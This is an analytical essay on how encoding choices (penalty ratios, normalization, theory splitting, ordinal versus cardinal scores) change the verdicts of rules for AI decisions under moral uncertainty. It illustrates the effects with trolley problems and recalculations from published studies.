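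A case from Szabo and Modgil shows how the available options can matter morally. In a simulation, a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall, which will probably kill its passenger. People judge that it should swerve. In a wider tunnel, the car could also slide along the wall, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Utilitarianism still favours the sharp swerve, but Szabo and Modgil argue that swerving is now supererogatory (good, but more than morality requires), so they would lower the credence in utilitarianism's verdict. If they are right, a new option can be a good reason to reconsider the old ones, and a rule that ignored every such addition would be mistaken.

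Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the probabilities they started with, and says the proposal's supporters have not justified this weighting. He also notes that without weights, the variance is undefined for some theories that set no limit on how good or bad an option can be. Total utilitarianism is an example, since there could always be an option with more happiness. Adding weights makes the variance defined only if extreme options receive a small enough share of the total weight.

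Even small weights can change the verdict. In the one-step doomsday problem with the published scores, if doomsday gets 0.1% of the weight and the other two options share the rest equally, the agent still never switches for $X$ up to 10. If doomsday gets 0.01%, the agent switches when $X$ is above about 8.7. A designer would need to know to within a factor of ten how much weight to give a catastrophe nobody intends to cause, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

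### Dividing a theory in two

The list of theories raises a similar problem, which Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate with an alternative form of Nash voting. In this version, each theory's budget equals its credence, and the system adds up the votes without weighting them.

Suppose that a vote costs the square of its size, and that an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology faces a single classic trolley problem. Each theory spends its whole budget on its favoured option, so its vote is the square root of its credence. The designer then learns of a subtle distinction between two kinds of deontology and gives each 20%, although both still favour doing nothing:

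| List of theories | Votes for doing nothing | Votes for switching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deontology | $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$ | $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ | Switch |
| Two deontologies | $2\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.89$ | $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ | Do nothing |

Halving a theory's budget reduces its vote by only about 29%, so two theories with half the budget each can outvote the original. A deontology with 10% credence would defeat a utilitarianism with 90% if the designer divided the deontology into ten equal parts.

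The usual form of Nash voting, with equal budgets and votes multiplied by credence, prevents this. Every theory then gets a vote of the same size, $v$, so deontology contributes $0.4v$ before it is split into two variants and $0.2v+0.2v$ afterwards. The problem also disappears if the cost of a vote equals its size, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments. Expected choice-worthiness and variance voting also avoid it, because identical variants have identical scores and their credences add up.

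The verdict of My Favorite Theory can change with how the theories are listed. With 55% credence in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology, the agent pushes the man in the double trolley problem. If the designer divides utilitarianism into two equal variants, each has 27.5%, so deontology becomes the favourite and the agent does nothing. Gustafsson, who rejects My Favorite Theory for other reasons, thinks this objection can be answered by counting two theories as one if the agent is certain never to face a case in which they recommend different things.

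MacAskill gives a counterexample to that answer. Someone is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but does not know how much more. Versions of prioritarianism that differ on this count as separate theories because they might disagree in some future case, and each could have less credence than utilitarianism. My Favorite Theory would then follow utilitarianism even where every version of prioritarianism conflicts with it. Gustafsson replies that if these versions clearly belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping theories that My Favorite Theory could use.

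Under variance voting, grouping variants of a theory can change the verdict when the variants disagree. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in deontology, and faces a single classic trolley problem with five people on the track. Half of the deontological credence goes to a variant that prefers doing nothing by 1 point, and half to a variant that prefers switching by 0.8. If the variants vote separately, switching wins with 70% of the credence. If the designer averages them first, the combined deontology prefers doing nothing by 0.1 points. Normalization then makes this preference as large as utilitarianism's preference for switching, so doing nothing wins by 60% to 40%.

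MacAskill and colleagues found that averaging comparable theories first, as Ecoffet and Lehman recommend, can make an agent respond perversely to new evidence. In their example, theory 1 has a credence of 4/9 and only ranks the options, with A first, B second and C last. The other two theories share a unit:

| Option | Theory 2 (credence 2/9) | Theory 3 (credence 3/9) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
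| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

Averaging theories 2 and 3 first produces a combined theory that favours C and has 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the agent then rejects theory 2 and scales up its other credences, theory 1 has 4/7 and A wins. Theory 2 also favours A, so rejecting it makes its own preferred option win. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping comparable theories separate but rescaling them together, by the spread of all their scores on the shared scale. A then wins both before and after the agent rejects theory 2.

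## Whether a theory has one correct encoding

One reply is that two encodings with different verdicts are two different theories. This reply has already come up for penalty ratios and causal scope, and it applies to most of the other re-encodings too. An agent unsure which theory is correct should divide its credence between them. The encoder then has no choice left to make, and doubt about the size of a penalty becomes ordinary moral uncertainty.

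Tarsney's definition of a theory in *Vive la Différence?* fits this reply. Tarsney defines a theory as a consistent set of assessments that leaves no further question of the same kind open. By that standard, "pushing is worse than switching" is a description rather than a theory. Many theories satisfy it, one for each view about how much worse pushing is.

The reply works where the theory fixes the ratios, as it does for a utilitarian who values years of life. Someone who encodes that theory by counting people instead has encoded it incorrectly.

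If a theory doesn't fix the ratio between two penalties, the encoder can include several versions of it, but must then choose how to divide the theory's credence among them. The trolley figures here and below are new calculations from Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, with five people on the main track and, unless stated otherwise, credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology. Suppose two versions of deontology share the 45%. Both set the penalty for switching at 1, but one sets the penalty for pushing at 1.2 and the other at 4. Under variance voting, the agent switches the trolley if the stricter version gets more than about a quarter of deontology's credence, and pushes the man otherwise.

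A designer with no evidence about the ratio might spread the credence evenly, either over the penalty for pushing or over the probability at which a risk of pushing becomes as bad as switching for certain. If the penalty runs from 1 to 4, the first method gives an average penalty of 2.5. For the same range of theories, the probability runs from 1/4 to 1, and the second method gives an average penalty of about 1.85. Expected choice-worthiness selects switching only if the average exceeds about 2.2, so the agent switches under the first method and pushes the man under the second.

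Moving the problem to the credences still helps, because credences should be based on evidence, such as what deontologists think about particular cases, whereas a penalty that a programmer picked to keep training stable is not based on any. But the reply assumes that there is a correct ratio to be uncertain about. A deontologist may think that pushing is worse than switching but that there is no fact about how many times worse. Every version with a definite ratio then misrepresents her view, and so does any mixture of these versions.

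### Scores from gambles

The best candidate for fixing the ratios is the way a theory ranks gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a ranking determines a set of scores if it meets four conditions:

- *Completeness:* of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
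- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

If a theory's ranking meets all four, there is a score function $W$ such that, for any gambles $L$ and $M$,

$$L \text{ is at least as good as } M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,W(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x M(x)\,W(x)$$

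where $L(x)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $x$. Any other function that does the same job has the form $kW+c$, with $k$ positive.

In the double trolley problem, we can score doing nothing at 0 and pushing at −1, which fixes the zero point and scale, the only two free choices. If a theory ranks switching as exactly as bad as a gamble with probability $q$ of pushing and otherwise doing nothing, switching must score $-q$, the gamble's average. Pushing is then $1/q$ times as bad as switching. A theory that ranks gambles in this way has one correct encoding apart from its scale and zero point, and variance voting cancels both, so the reply succeeds completely for such a theory.

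### Whether deontological theories rank gambles

Philosophers disagree about how a prohibition applies to an act that might break it. Tarsney discusses a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which a skier will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots him. A deontological theory permits shooting him if he means to kill them and absolutely forbids it if he is unaware of the danger, but nobody knows which is the case. One answer is a threshold, under which the prohibition applies if the agent thinks the act would more likely than not break it.

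This view gives definite verdicts about gambles, but no scores can represent it. Suppose a deontologist accepts the threshold and thinks that pushing is worse than switching and switching is worse than lying. She treats a gamble between pushing and doing nothing as pushing if the chance of pushing is above one half, and as innocent otherwise. The gamble therefore becomes worse than switching once that chance passes one half, which implies that pushing is twice as bad as switching. By the same test, switching is twice as bad as lying, so pushing should be four times as bad as lying. But comparing pushing with lying directly implies that pushing is only twice as bad.

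An absolutist who rejects every risk of pushing, however small, violates continuity, as the discussion of lexical priority explained. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, adds a large group of theories on which people may do less than the best. On one such theory, a person may give $1,000 to charity or keep it, but if she gives, she should give online rather than by post, because the money arrives sooner at no extra cost. Giving online and keeping the money would need equal scores, because neither is required. The same is true of giving by post and keeping the money. The two ways of giving would then also have equal scores, although the theory ranks giving online higher.

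A designer could ignore the difference between the two ways of giving and assign the same score to giving and keeping. Hedden points out that any rival theory would then determine the verdict. Someone almost certain that giving is admirable but optional would have to keep the money because of a tiny credence in a mild form of egoism. If giving scored higher, someone certain of the theory would have to give, although the theory makes giving optional.

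Decision theorists have argued about the four conditions for decades, and Tarsney takes this as evidence that a rational person can doubt them. The opposing view is that it is irrational to have any credence in a theory that violates the conditions. Tarsney finds this view implicit in some earlier work but knows of nobody who openly defends it.

### Theories that do not supply cardinal scores

Tarsney calls the resulting difficulty the problem of structural diversity. Some theories only sort options into permitted and forbidden. Others rank options, put several kinds of value in strict order of priority, or allow infinite value. Common-sense morality allows precise comparisons when the question is how many people to help, but only rough ones when beauty is at stake.

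A program's outputs can look cardinal even when the theory it is based on is ordinal. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes AI models that return a probability between 0 and 1 for a label. This probability is not a degree of choice-worthiness, so the method uses the outputs of a model based on an ordinal theory only as a ranking.

*Structural enrichment*, one of three ways Tarsney compares for combining theories with different formats, adds information to the sparser theories. It usually converts a ranking into Borda scores, then normalizes these and the other theories' scores by their variance. Ecoffet and Lehman use only cardinal scores, partly because the Borda count is, in their view, a principled way to make an ordinal deontology cardinal. They also mention reinforcement-learning methods that work with rankings or strict priorities, but leave them to future work.

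The Borda count makes every step in a ranking the same size. In the double trolley problem, this gives deontology scores of −2, −1 and 0, so pushing is twice as bad as switching. Variance voting then selects switching. If the encoder also converts utilitarianism to Borda scores, the agent pushes the man, as under the ordinary Borda count. The scores also depend on which options are available. If deontology ranked another option between pushing and switching, pushing would become three times as bad as switching.

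Tarsney objects that infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking and that nothing in a purely ordinal theory favours one of them. The Borda count is the strongest candidate for a natural choice, because it treats all steps in a ranking as equal and has several attractive formal properties that similar scoring rules lack. But those properties are reasons for choosing a voting rule, not evidence that a deontologist thinks pushing is twice as bad as switching.

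*Structural depletion* discards information until all the theories have the same format. For example, an agent might choose the option most likely to be permissible. Tarsney shows that this can lead to a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below an available alternative, however the theories are rescaled. In his example, an agent faces three choices in a row and considers three theories equally likely. In each choice, two theories rank one option higher by 1 point and the third ranks the other higher by 10, with a different theory in the minority each time. An agent who always follows the majority scores 2 points under each theory, when the opposite choices would have scored 10.

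Tarsney tentatively favours *multi-stage aggregation*. This method first combines similar theories by the rule that suits them best, then combines the results using only the information that every theory supplies. In Tarsney's example, Betty can save five people by destroying a runaway truck, but doing so would kill its innocent driver and destroy a dozen priceless artworks.

| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
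|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Deontology that requires killing the driver | 25% | permissible | impermissible |
| Deontology that forbids killing the driver | 15% | impermissible | permissible |

Destroying the truck has a 55% chance of being permissible, so depletion recommends it. On the multi-stage method, Betty first averages the two theories about value, which share a unit. Together they favour doing nothing, because the loss is so large according to the theory that values beauty. Adding their 60% to the 15% from the stricter deontology gives 75% for doing nothing, so Betty leaves the truck alone.

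If deontology supplies only permissions in the double trolley problem, the size of its penalties doesn't matter under this method, and the agent follows the larger bloc and pushes the man. But the encoder still has to decide which format deontology has. If the encoder treats it as cardinal, with the published scores, and variance voting is the best rule for the two theories, the agent switches the trolley instead.

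Multi-stage methods can also give perverse results when new evidence comes in, as merging comparable theories did in the example from MacAskill and colleagues. Tarsney replies that almost every plausible rival method has the same defect when the agent is uncertain about both facts and morality.

Kolker and colleagues avoid a shared format in a different way. Stakeholders rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed, and the values of a higher theory come before those of a lower one. Where two theories tie, the planner compares arguments for and against each policy. This method needs no exchange rate between a death and a broken duty, but it replaces credences with a ranking, so a theory at the top can outweigh everything below it.

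### Ranges instead of single numbers

Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, doubts that anyone should take purely ordinal theories seriously. Such a theory can rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it cannot imply that the first gap is small and the second is large. Carr thinks most theories that look ordinal contain some information about the sizes of gaps, though not enough for exact scores.

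Carr uses a set of score functions to represent a theory that has no single correct one. For example, a deontologist might hold only that pushing is between 1.2 and 4 times as bad as switching. The set does not describe uncertainty about a hidden true score, just as giving Chile's latitude as a range does not mean that the country has a single latitude we don't know.

With the penalty for switching still at 1, the agent can calculate expected choice-worthiness for every ratio in that range. Doing nothing always comes last. The choice between the other two options depends on which of the rules that Carr surveys the agent uses:

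- A rule that permits any option that comes first on at least one set of scores permits both pushing and switching.
- A cautious rule compares the lowest totals, which are −2.35 for pushing and −1.55 for switching, and selects switching.
- An optimistic rule compares the highest totals, −1.09 and −1.55, and selects pushing.
- A mixed rule gives some weight to the lowest total and the rest to the highest. It selects pushing if the weight on the lowest total is less than about 0.37.

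The range is useful because it shows which conclusions don't depend on an exact ratio. But deciding between pushing and switching now requires choosing a rule or setting a new number, the weight given to the lowest total.

If the theory is purely ordinal, the set must include every pair of penalties that makes pushing worse than switching. Each of the three options then comes first for some pair, so the permissive rule allows all three. Carr accepts that such rules forbid very little when theories are purely ordinal. Where that seems too permissive, Carr suspects that the theory is not purely ordinal.

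When two theories each have a range of score functions, the agent must also decide which function from one theory to combine with which from the other. In Carr's example, two equally likely theories each have two score functions. Under one pairing, option A averages 4.5 or 0 and option B averages 1 or 2, so each comes first once and the permissive rule allows both. Under the other pairing, A averages 2.5 or 2 and B averages 1.5 both times, so only A is permissible. Neither theory determines the pairing. Including every possible pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can hide agreement between the theories, as when both assign something the same value even though neither assigns it a precise one.

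Carr's preferred solution is for the agent to consider hypotheses about the options instead of comparing whole theories. One hypothesis might be that an act is unacceptable but not evil, and another that it is monstrous. The agent stipulates how these hypotheses relate, so there is no pairing to discover. An encoder would still have to turn "monstrous" into a number or a range.

### Putting different theories on one scale

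Even a theory with definite ratios has no fixed unit. Hedden illustrates this with two theories about population, one based on total happiness and the other on average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from $x$ to $x/2$. The total rises by $6{,}000{,}000{,}000\,x$ while the average falls by $x/2$. If the encoder uses these figures as scores, expected choice-worthiness favours the policy unless the agent's credence in the average theory exceeds 99.99999999%. Multiplying the average theory's scores by a large number only moves this threshold, and neither theory determines where it should be.

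Andrew Sepielli once proposed matching the theories' scores in cases where they agree. The total and average theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant. Both rank a happiness of 10 above 4 and 4 above 2, and on both the first gap is three times the second, so the encoder could give these worlds the same scores on both theories. But the theories agree equally well about worlds with two inhabitants at those levels, where the totals are 20, 8 and 4 and the averages are still 10, 4 and 2. Matching the scores there instead makes the total theory's unit half as large. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal.

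Tarsney's alternative compares theories through a good that both value for the same reasons, so it depends on the theories' content and not just on matching ratios. It can also give a partial answer. Suppose one theory counts everyone's welfare equally and another gives people below a certain standard of living twice the weight of those above it. Relative to the first theory, the second might count the badly off double or the well off half. If it holds that deprivation is an extra harm, the badly off count double. If it includes no explanation for the weighting, Tarsney suggests that a unit of welfare for the badly off matters between one and two times as much on this theory as on the first. That range is enough to decide many cases.

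Tarsney offers no such basis for comparing utilitarianism with absolutist deontology. Killing an innocent person seems clearly worse on a Kantian view than allowing $1,000 of damage to a wealthy owner's car is on a utilitarian one, but this intuition limits the exchange rate only very loosely. If there is nothing better, Tarsney suggests comparing theories within groups that share enough content and using another method, perhaps a best guess, between the groups.

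Another approach is to work backwards from human judgments about what an uncertain person should do. Jacob Ross gives the example of a diner choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap. Saying that the choice matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on a traditional one means, roughly, that the diner should order the wrap once her credence in Singer's theory exceeds 1%. Stefan Riedener proved that if such judgments and each theory's ranking are coherent, the theories can be put on scales for which expected choice-worthiness reproduces the judgments. Riedener also defends a constructivist view, on which comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about how to act under uncertainty and do not exist before it.

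In the classic trolley problem, the method would start from a judgment such as "with five people on the track, switch if utilitarianism is more likely than not." Switching saves four people on balance, so the deontological penalty for switching must equal the harm to four people. That penalty implies that with nine people on the track, the agent should switch once its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 33%. If people still set the threshold at 50%, no common scale would fit their judgments, and they would be following something closer to majority rule.

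Hedden objects that this procedure is circular if its purpose is to tell uncertain agents what to do, because it begins with judgments about what they should do. It could still make a set of judgments consistent, but Hedden has few firm intuitions of this kind and suspects that most readers don't either. According to Carr, MacAskill instead bases such comparisons on objective degrees of choice-worthiness, which he thinks options have just as objects have electric charge whatever unit physicists use. If he is right, there is a correct scale, but an encoder still needs a way to find it.

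Hedden concludes more broadly that even if each theory fits some formal framework, there is no reason to expect one framework to fit them all. Hedden also suggests that philosophy may not need an account of what people should do given their moral uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this goes too far. People also face incomparable values within a single theory, for example when loyalty to country conflicts with loyalty to family, and nobody concludes from this that investors should stop comparing expected returns. The sceptics' arguments are strongest against a single scale for utilitarianism and absolutist deontology, and much weaker against one for two theories that disagree only about whether beauty matters.

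### Duties written as penalties

Reinforcement learning requires a number at every step, so it matters what kind of moral claim such a number can express. Knoks and Slavkovik approach this through metanormative theory, which studies the basic concepts that all moral theories share. They contrast good and bad, which come in degrees, with right and wrong, which do not. They also discuss reasons for and against an act. Reasons come in degrees too, so one can outweigh another, but they are features of a situation rather than properties of the act.

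A reward comes in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it can represent goodness, badness or the strength of a reason, but not rightness or wrongness, which apply to actions and policies. In a system with a moral reward function, an action is right if it belongs to the policy that maximizes moral reward.

A penalty of 4 for pushing therefore represents a reason of a certain strength against pushing, not a verdict that pushing is wrong. Whether pushing is wrong depends on the total once everything else is included. If the total favours pushing, pushing is right by the reward function's standard.

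To reflect that wrongness has no degrees, an encoder could give every wrong act the same penalty. In the double trolley problem, deontology's scores would then be −1 for pushing, −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. Switching can never win when pushing carries no greater penalty, and with the usual credences the agent pushes the man whether the theories are aggregated by expected choice-worthiness or by variance voting.

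Knoks and Slavkovik also see problems with treating rewards as reasons. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, and they differ in kind. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child does the right thing, but the promise still gives her a reason to apologize. A single reward doesn't preserve these separate reasons. If saving the child scores 5 and breaking the promise scores −1, the total is 4, but a less important rescue that breaks no promise could also total 4.

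Knoks and Slavkovik regard separate reward functions for separate values as an improvement, and discuss a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks such functions in a fixed order. The fixed order is also a weakness, because a promise that matters less than a child's life might matter more than someone's welfare in another situation. They are more critical of a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts. Part of its training used rewards that combined the game's aims with the intended moral penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for classifying the agent's behaviour as moral or immoral without a separate moral reward function. By that standard, a designer who subtracts a moral penalty from a task reward should at least keep the two functions separate.

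Keeping the moral function separate does not make it correct. Abel and colleagues describe a toy problem, "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask. In one of the two possible situations, killing three people earns a reward of 3. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that killing them is then morally right by the system's own definition. An agent that learned this policy perfectly would give its designers no sign that the reward was wrong, so they would have to check the reward against moral judgments from outside the system.

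## Testing whether a verdict survives re-encoding

A designer who cannot show that one encoding is correct can still use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much the choice matters. The designer encodes the theories in several defensible ways, applies the same aggregation rule to each version, and checks whether the verdict changes. The effect of changing the encoding can then be compared with the effect of changing the rule while keeping the encoding fixed.

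The trolley results below are new calculations. They use five people on the main track, credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology, and a spread measured over the three options.

### Changing the rule and changing the encoding

The table applies four rules to the published scores for the double trolley problem and to three re-encodings from earlier sections.

| Encoding | My Favorite Theory | Borda count | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting |
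|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Push | Push | Switch | Switch |
| Penalty for pushing cut from 4 to 1.2 | Push | Push | Push | Push |
| Utilitarianism counts life-years | Push | Do nothing | Push | Do nothing |
| Deontology charges allowed harm in full | Push | Push | Switch | Switch |

Within the table's rows, 24 pairs of verdicts differ only in the rule used, and the verdict changes in 12 of them. Within its columns, another 24 pairs differ only in the encoding, and the verdict changes in 12 of those too. The counts happen to be equal because of which encodings the table includes, but both influences are too large to ignore.

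Re-encoding changes the verdict in none of the six comparisons for My Favorite Theory, three for the Borda count, four for expected choice-worthiness and five for variance voting. My Favorite Theory is stable here only because it ignores deontology, and pushing is utilitarianism's first choice in every row. Multiplying all of deontology's penalties by ten, which the table doesn't show, would change the verdict of expected choice-worthiness to doing nothing but wouldn't affect variance voting or the other two rules.

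Nash voting would give the same column as My Favorite Theory, because in a single decision between two theories the one with more credence can always secure its first choice. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this for the published scores. Apart from minor artifacts, their trained agents never chose the switch, regardless of the credences or the number of people on the track. When a vote cost the square of its size, the agents chose the switch near the point where the two theories had equal power. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect unstable training caused this, because the same version also produced a pointless outcome in another problem.

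Another method is to pick a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follow it. With the published scores, an agent using this method would push the man 55% of the time, do nothing 45% of the time and never switch. The method uses only each theory's first choice, so most re-encodings would not affect it. But a theory with 0.1% credence that ranked a catastrophe first would be picked in about one decision in a thousand, so an agent that makes many decisions would eventually cause the catastrophe.

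In most rows of the table, the encoding narrows the verdict but does not "predetermine" it. All four rules give the same verdict only in the second row, and that verdict still depends on the credences. With 80% credence in deontology, the verdict under all four would be to do nothing. In each of the other rows, the encoding leaves two possible options, and which one is chosen depends on the rule.

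### What the trolley experiments varied

Ecoffet and Lehman's study comes closest to a published test of re-encoding. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and mapped its choices every 500,000 steps, which produced 20 maps per experiment. Each of the 90,000 points on a map records one episode at one combination of credence and number of people on the main track.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained only once for each variant because they meant the maps to be qualitative. The 90,000 points therefore describe one trained agent in detail but don't show how much a second training run would differ. They normally published the last of the 20 maps. Where training was unstable, they published the one that best represented the equilibrium according to their "subjective assessment". They printed all 20 maps for those experiments, so readers can check the choice. Most of the instability was in Nash voting,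 including one experiment so unstable that they left it out of the main paper.

This barely weakens their main findings, which mostly follow from the formulas. The formulas alone show that expected choice-worthiness responds to a tenfold change in penalties and that a doomsday option alters the spread of scores. The exact credence at which an agent changes its choice is less certain. A study of penalty ratios would need to detect shifts in that credence, and one run per variant is not enough to distinguish a small shift from training noise.

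Ecoffet and Lehman varied the credences, the number of people on the track, the aggregation rule, the cost of votes, the overall scale of deontology's penalties and whether one extra option was available. Their "altered deontology" changed a penalty ratio, but only for opponents during training. They did not test agents on different penalty ratios, on different rules about which harms count or on any discount factor other than 1, so their experiments provide no evidence about whether a verdict survives those changes.

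They found one cause of changed verdicts that is unrelated to the scores. In their guard trolley problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. The lie is neutral under utilitarianism and mildly wrong under deontology, so lying and then not pushing has no benefit under either theory. Agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method, often did this anyway. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best possible action will follow, and "best" was defined separately for each theory. Utilitarianism therefore cast a strong vote for the lie as a step towards the push, but was then outvoted on the push itself.

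This error is known as the illusion of control. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided it by estimating each action's value from what the agent would actually do next. The theories' scores were the same under both methods, so a researcher who compares encodings by training agents needs to keep the learning algorithm fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm's effects could be mistaken for effects of the encoding.

### Adding and reranking theories

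Kolker and colleagues varied which theories a planner considers and how they rank. Their planner combines theories by comparing arguments, a method that *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The method tests whether a decision would look flawed in hindsight under each possible outcome.

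Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they get nothing, but they can still defend the choice because the chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple. They would have no such defence for passing up that chance and taking the apple. The method therefore recommends the coin toss.

The 2025 planner applies this test to whole policies. A possible outcome of one policy faces an objection from a possible outcome of another if some theory ranks the second outcome higher and also expected the second policy to do better at the time of the decision. If a higher-ranked theory favours the first policy, it blocks the objection. The planner then calculates the policy's "non-acceptability",

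$$\mathcal{N}(\pi)=\sum_h P(h)\,n(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the course of events $h$, and $n(h)$ is the number of objections to it. The policy with the lowest total wins. Each comparison takes place within a single theory, so multiplying a theory's scores by a positive number makes no difference and the method needs no normalization.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten minutes without insulin he has a 60% chance of dying, while Carla's chance is 10% if he takes hers. If he tries to reach her house, he has a 20% chance of being caught and forced to wait. Only Hal's well-being matters under one theory, and only Carla's under another. Some versions add an absolute ban on stealing, or one that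 allows it if Hal leaves compensation.

| Theories and their ranking | Expected score for Hal | Expected score for Carla | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla first, then Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal first, then Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the absolute ban equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal and the compensation rule equal, then Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

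Ranking Carla first makes Hal stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. Ranking Hal first removes the objections, since his theory now blocks Carla's, but it leaves the expected outcomes as they were when the theories were equal.

Adding the absolute ban at equal rank also leaves the expected outcomes unchanged, although non-acceptability more than doubles. Part of that rise comes from how the planner counts, because with the same policies under comparison, another theory of equal rank can only add objections. The measure therefore depends on how finely someone divides the theories. If a designer listed the ban as two identical theories, each of its objections would count twice, and with enough copies the planner would make Hal wait. In the last row, Kolker and colleagues both added compensation and moved Carla's theory down the ranking, so either change could have caused the fall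 in non-acceptability from 0.237 to 0.147.

The study does not vary the scores within a theory, and in the first three rows there is little to vary. Each theory there cares about one person's survival, so any two encodings of it differ only in scale and zero point. The exchange rate between the two people would matter if a single utilitarian theory covered both. Adding their expected scores gives −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting, so a planner that maximized the total would steal by a narrow margin. If harm to Carla counted for about 16% more than harm to Hal, the planner would tell him to wait. Someone who thinks that Hal would be causing Carla's death but only allowing his own could easily accept a difference of that size. (These totals and the 16% are calculated from the published table.)

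### Credences that differ between actions

The trolley calculations give a theory the same credence for every option, whereas Szabo and Modgil let the credence vary with how reliable the theory is for the action in question. Limited computing power makes utilitarian predictions less reliable, and rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park should carry little weight when an ambulance has to reach an injured person.

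Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability for each action, above 0 and at most 1. They propose either multiplying the theory's original credence by its reliability or taking the smaller of the two. In both cases, they then rescale the credences for each action to add up to 1.

In their most surprising result, the firefighting robot saves a patient although both of its theories rank saving the insulin higher. They prove that this kind of Pareto violation is possible whenever two conditions hold. First, the context must be able to shift the credences to any values. Second, the aggregation rule must be such that if one theory's score for A is higher than another theory's score for B, some credences for the two actions make A win. Both ways of adjusting credences meet the first condition, and expected choice-worthiness meets the second.

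The robot example depends heavily on its numbers, but Szabo and Modgil set aside how the scores are assigned and do not test this dependence. They set the reliability of act utilitarianism at 0.1 for both actions. If its reliability for saving the patient were above about 0.24, the robot would save the insulin. The result also depends on how credences are adjusted. Multiplying them by reliability gives the published totals of 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. Using the smaller of the credence and the reliability instead gives 2.5 for the insulin and 2.4 for the patient, so the robot follows the unanimous verdict and saves the insulin.

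Normalization would also remove the reversal. Variance voting subtracts each theory's mean score over the two actions and then divides by the spread, so both theories give the insulin 1 and the patient −1. The totals are then 1 and −1 whatever the credences. The general theorem still holds, but whether a particular robot will overrule a unanimous verdict depends on the scores, the reliabilities and the method for combining them. A sensitivity test would have to cover all three.

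### A model that lets users change the numbers

Rethink Priorities' public Moral Parliament Tool allows this kind of experiment, though it divides a charity budget among up to 19 hypothetical projects rather than making a single choice. Users fill a parliament with delegates of different worldviews, in proportion to their credence in each worldview, and choose a method for reaching a decision.

Each worldview is a list of weights from 0 to 1 on questions such as which creatures count, whether future people count, and how much pleasure, flourishing and justice matter. For example, the tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure or pain, and is strongly risk-averse. Every project has a matching list that describes whom it helps and how. Each project also has a "scale", the amount of good it would do if it succeeded, as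 judged by someone who valued all of its effects. The tool combines these numbers into a score for each project under each worldview.

The Cassandra Fund, a project that raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has a default scale more than a thousand times that of a tuberculosis project. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the fund still does poorly under expected choice-worthiness, approval voting and Nash bargaining, in which delegates negotiate over shares of the budget. Making its scale ten times larger makes it a favourite under expected choice-worthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting, which favours projects that are acceptable under many worldviews. The change does not affect the fund's score under some worldviews, such as one that values only people alive today and so gives no weight to the size of the future.

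Rethink Priorities classes scale as an empirical assumption, but scale also depends on whether a fund that prevents a catastrophe gets credit for the whole future it protects or only part of it. That is a question of causal scope, like which harms to attribute to an agent. The organization also chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings of the projects. This is a sensible way to start, but the rankings are then not evidence that the scales are right.

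The choice of method matters at least as much in another of its examples, a parliament based on a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Two thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of some kind. My Favorite Theory favours projects against global catastrophes. Expected choice-worthiness divides the money between shrimp welfare and reducing the risks of AI, while ranked-choice voting gives it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread the money across several causes.

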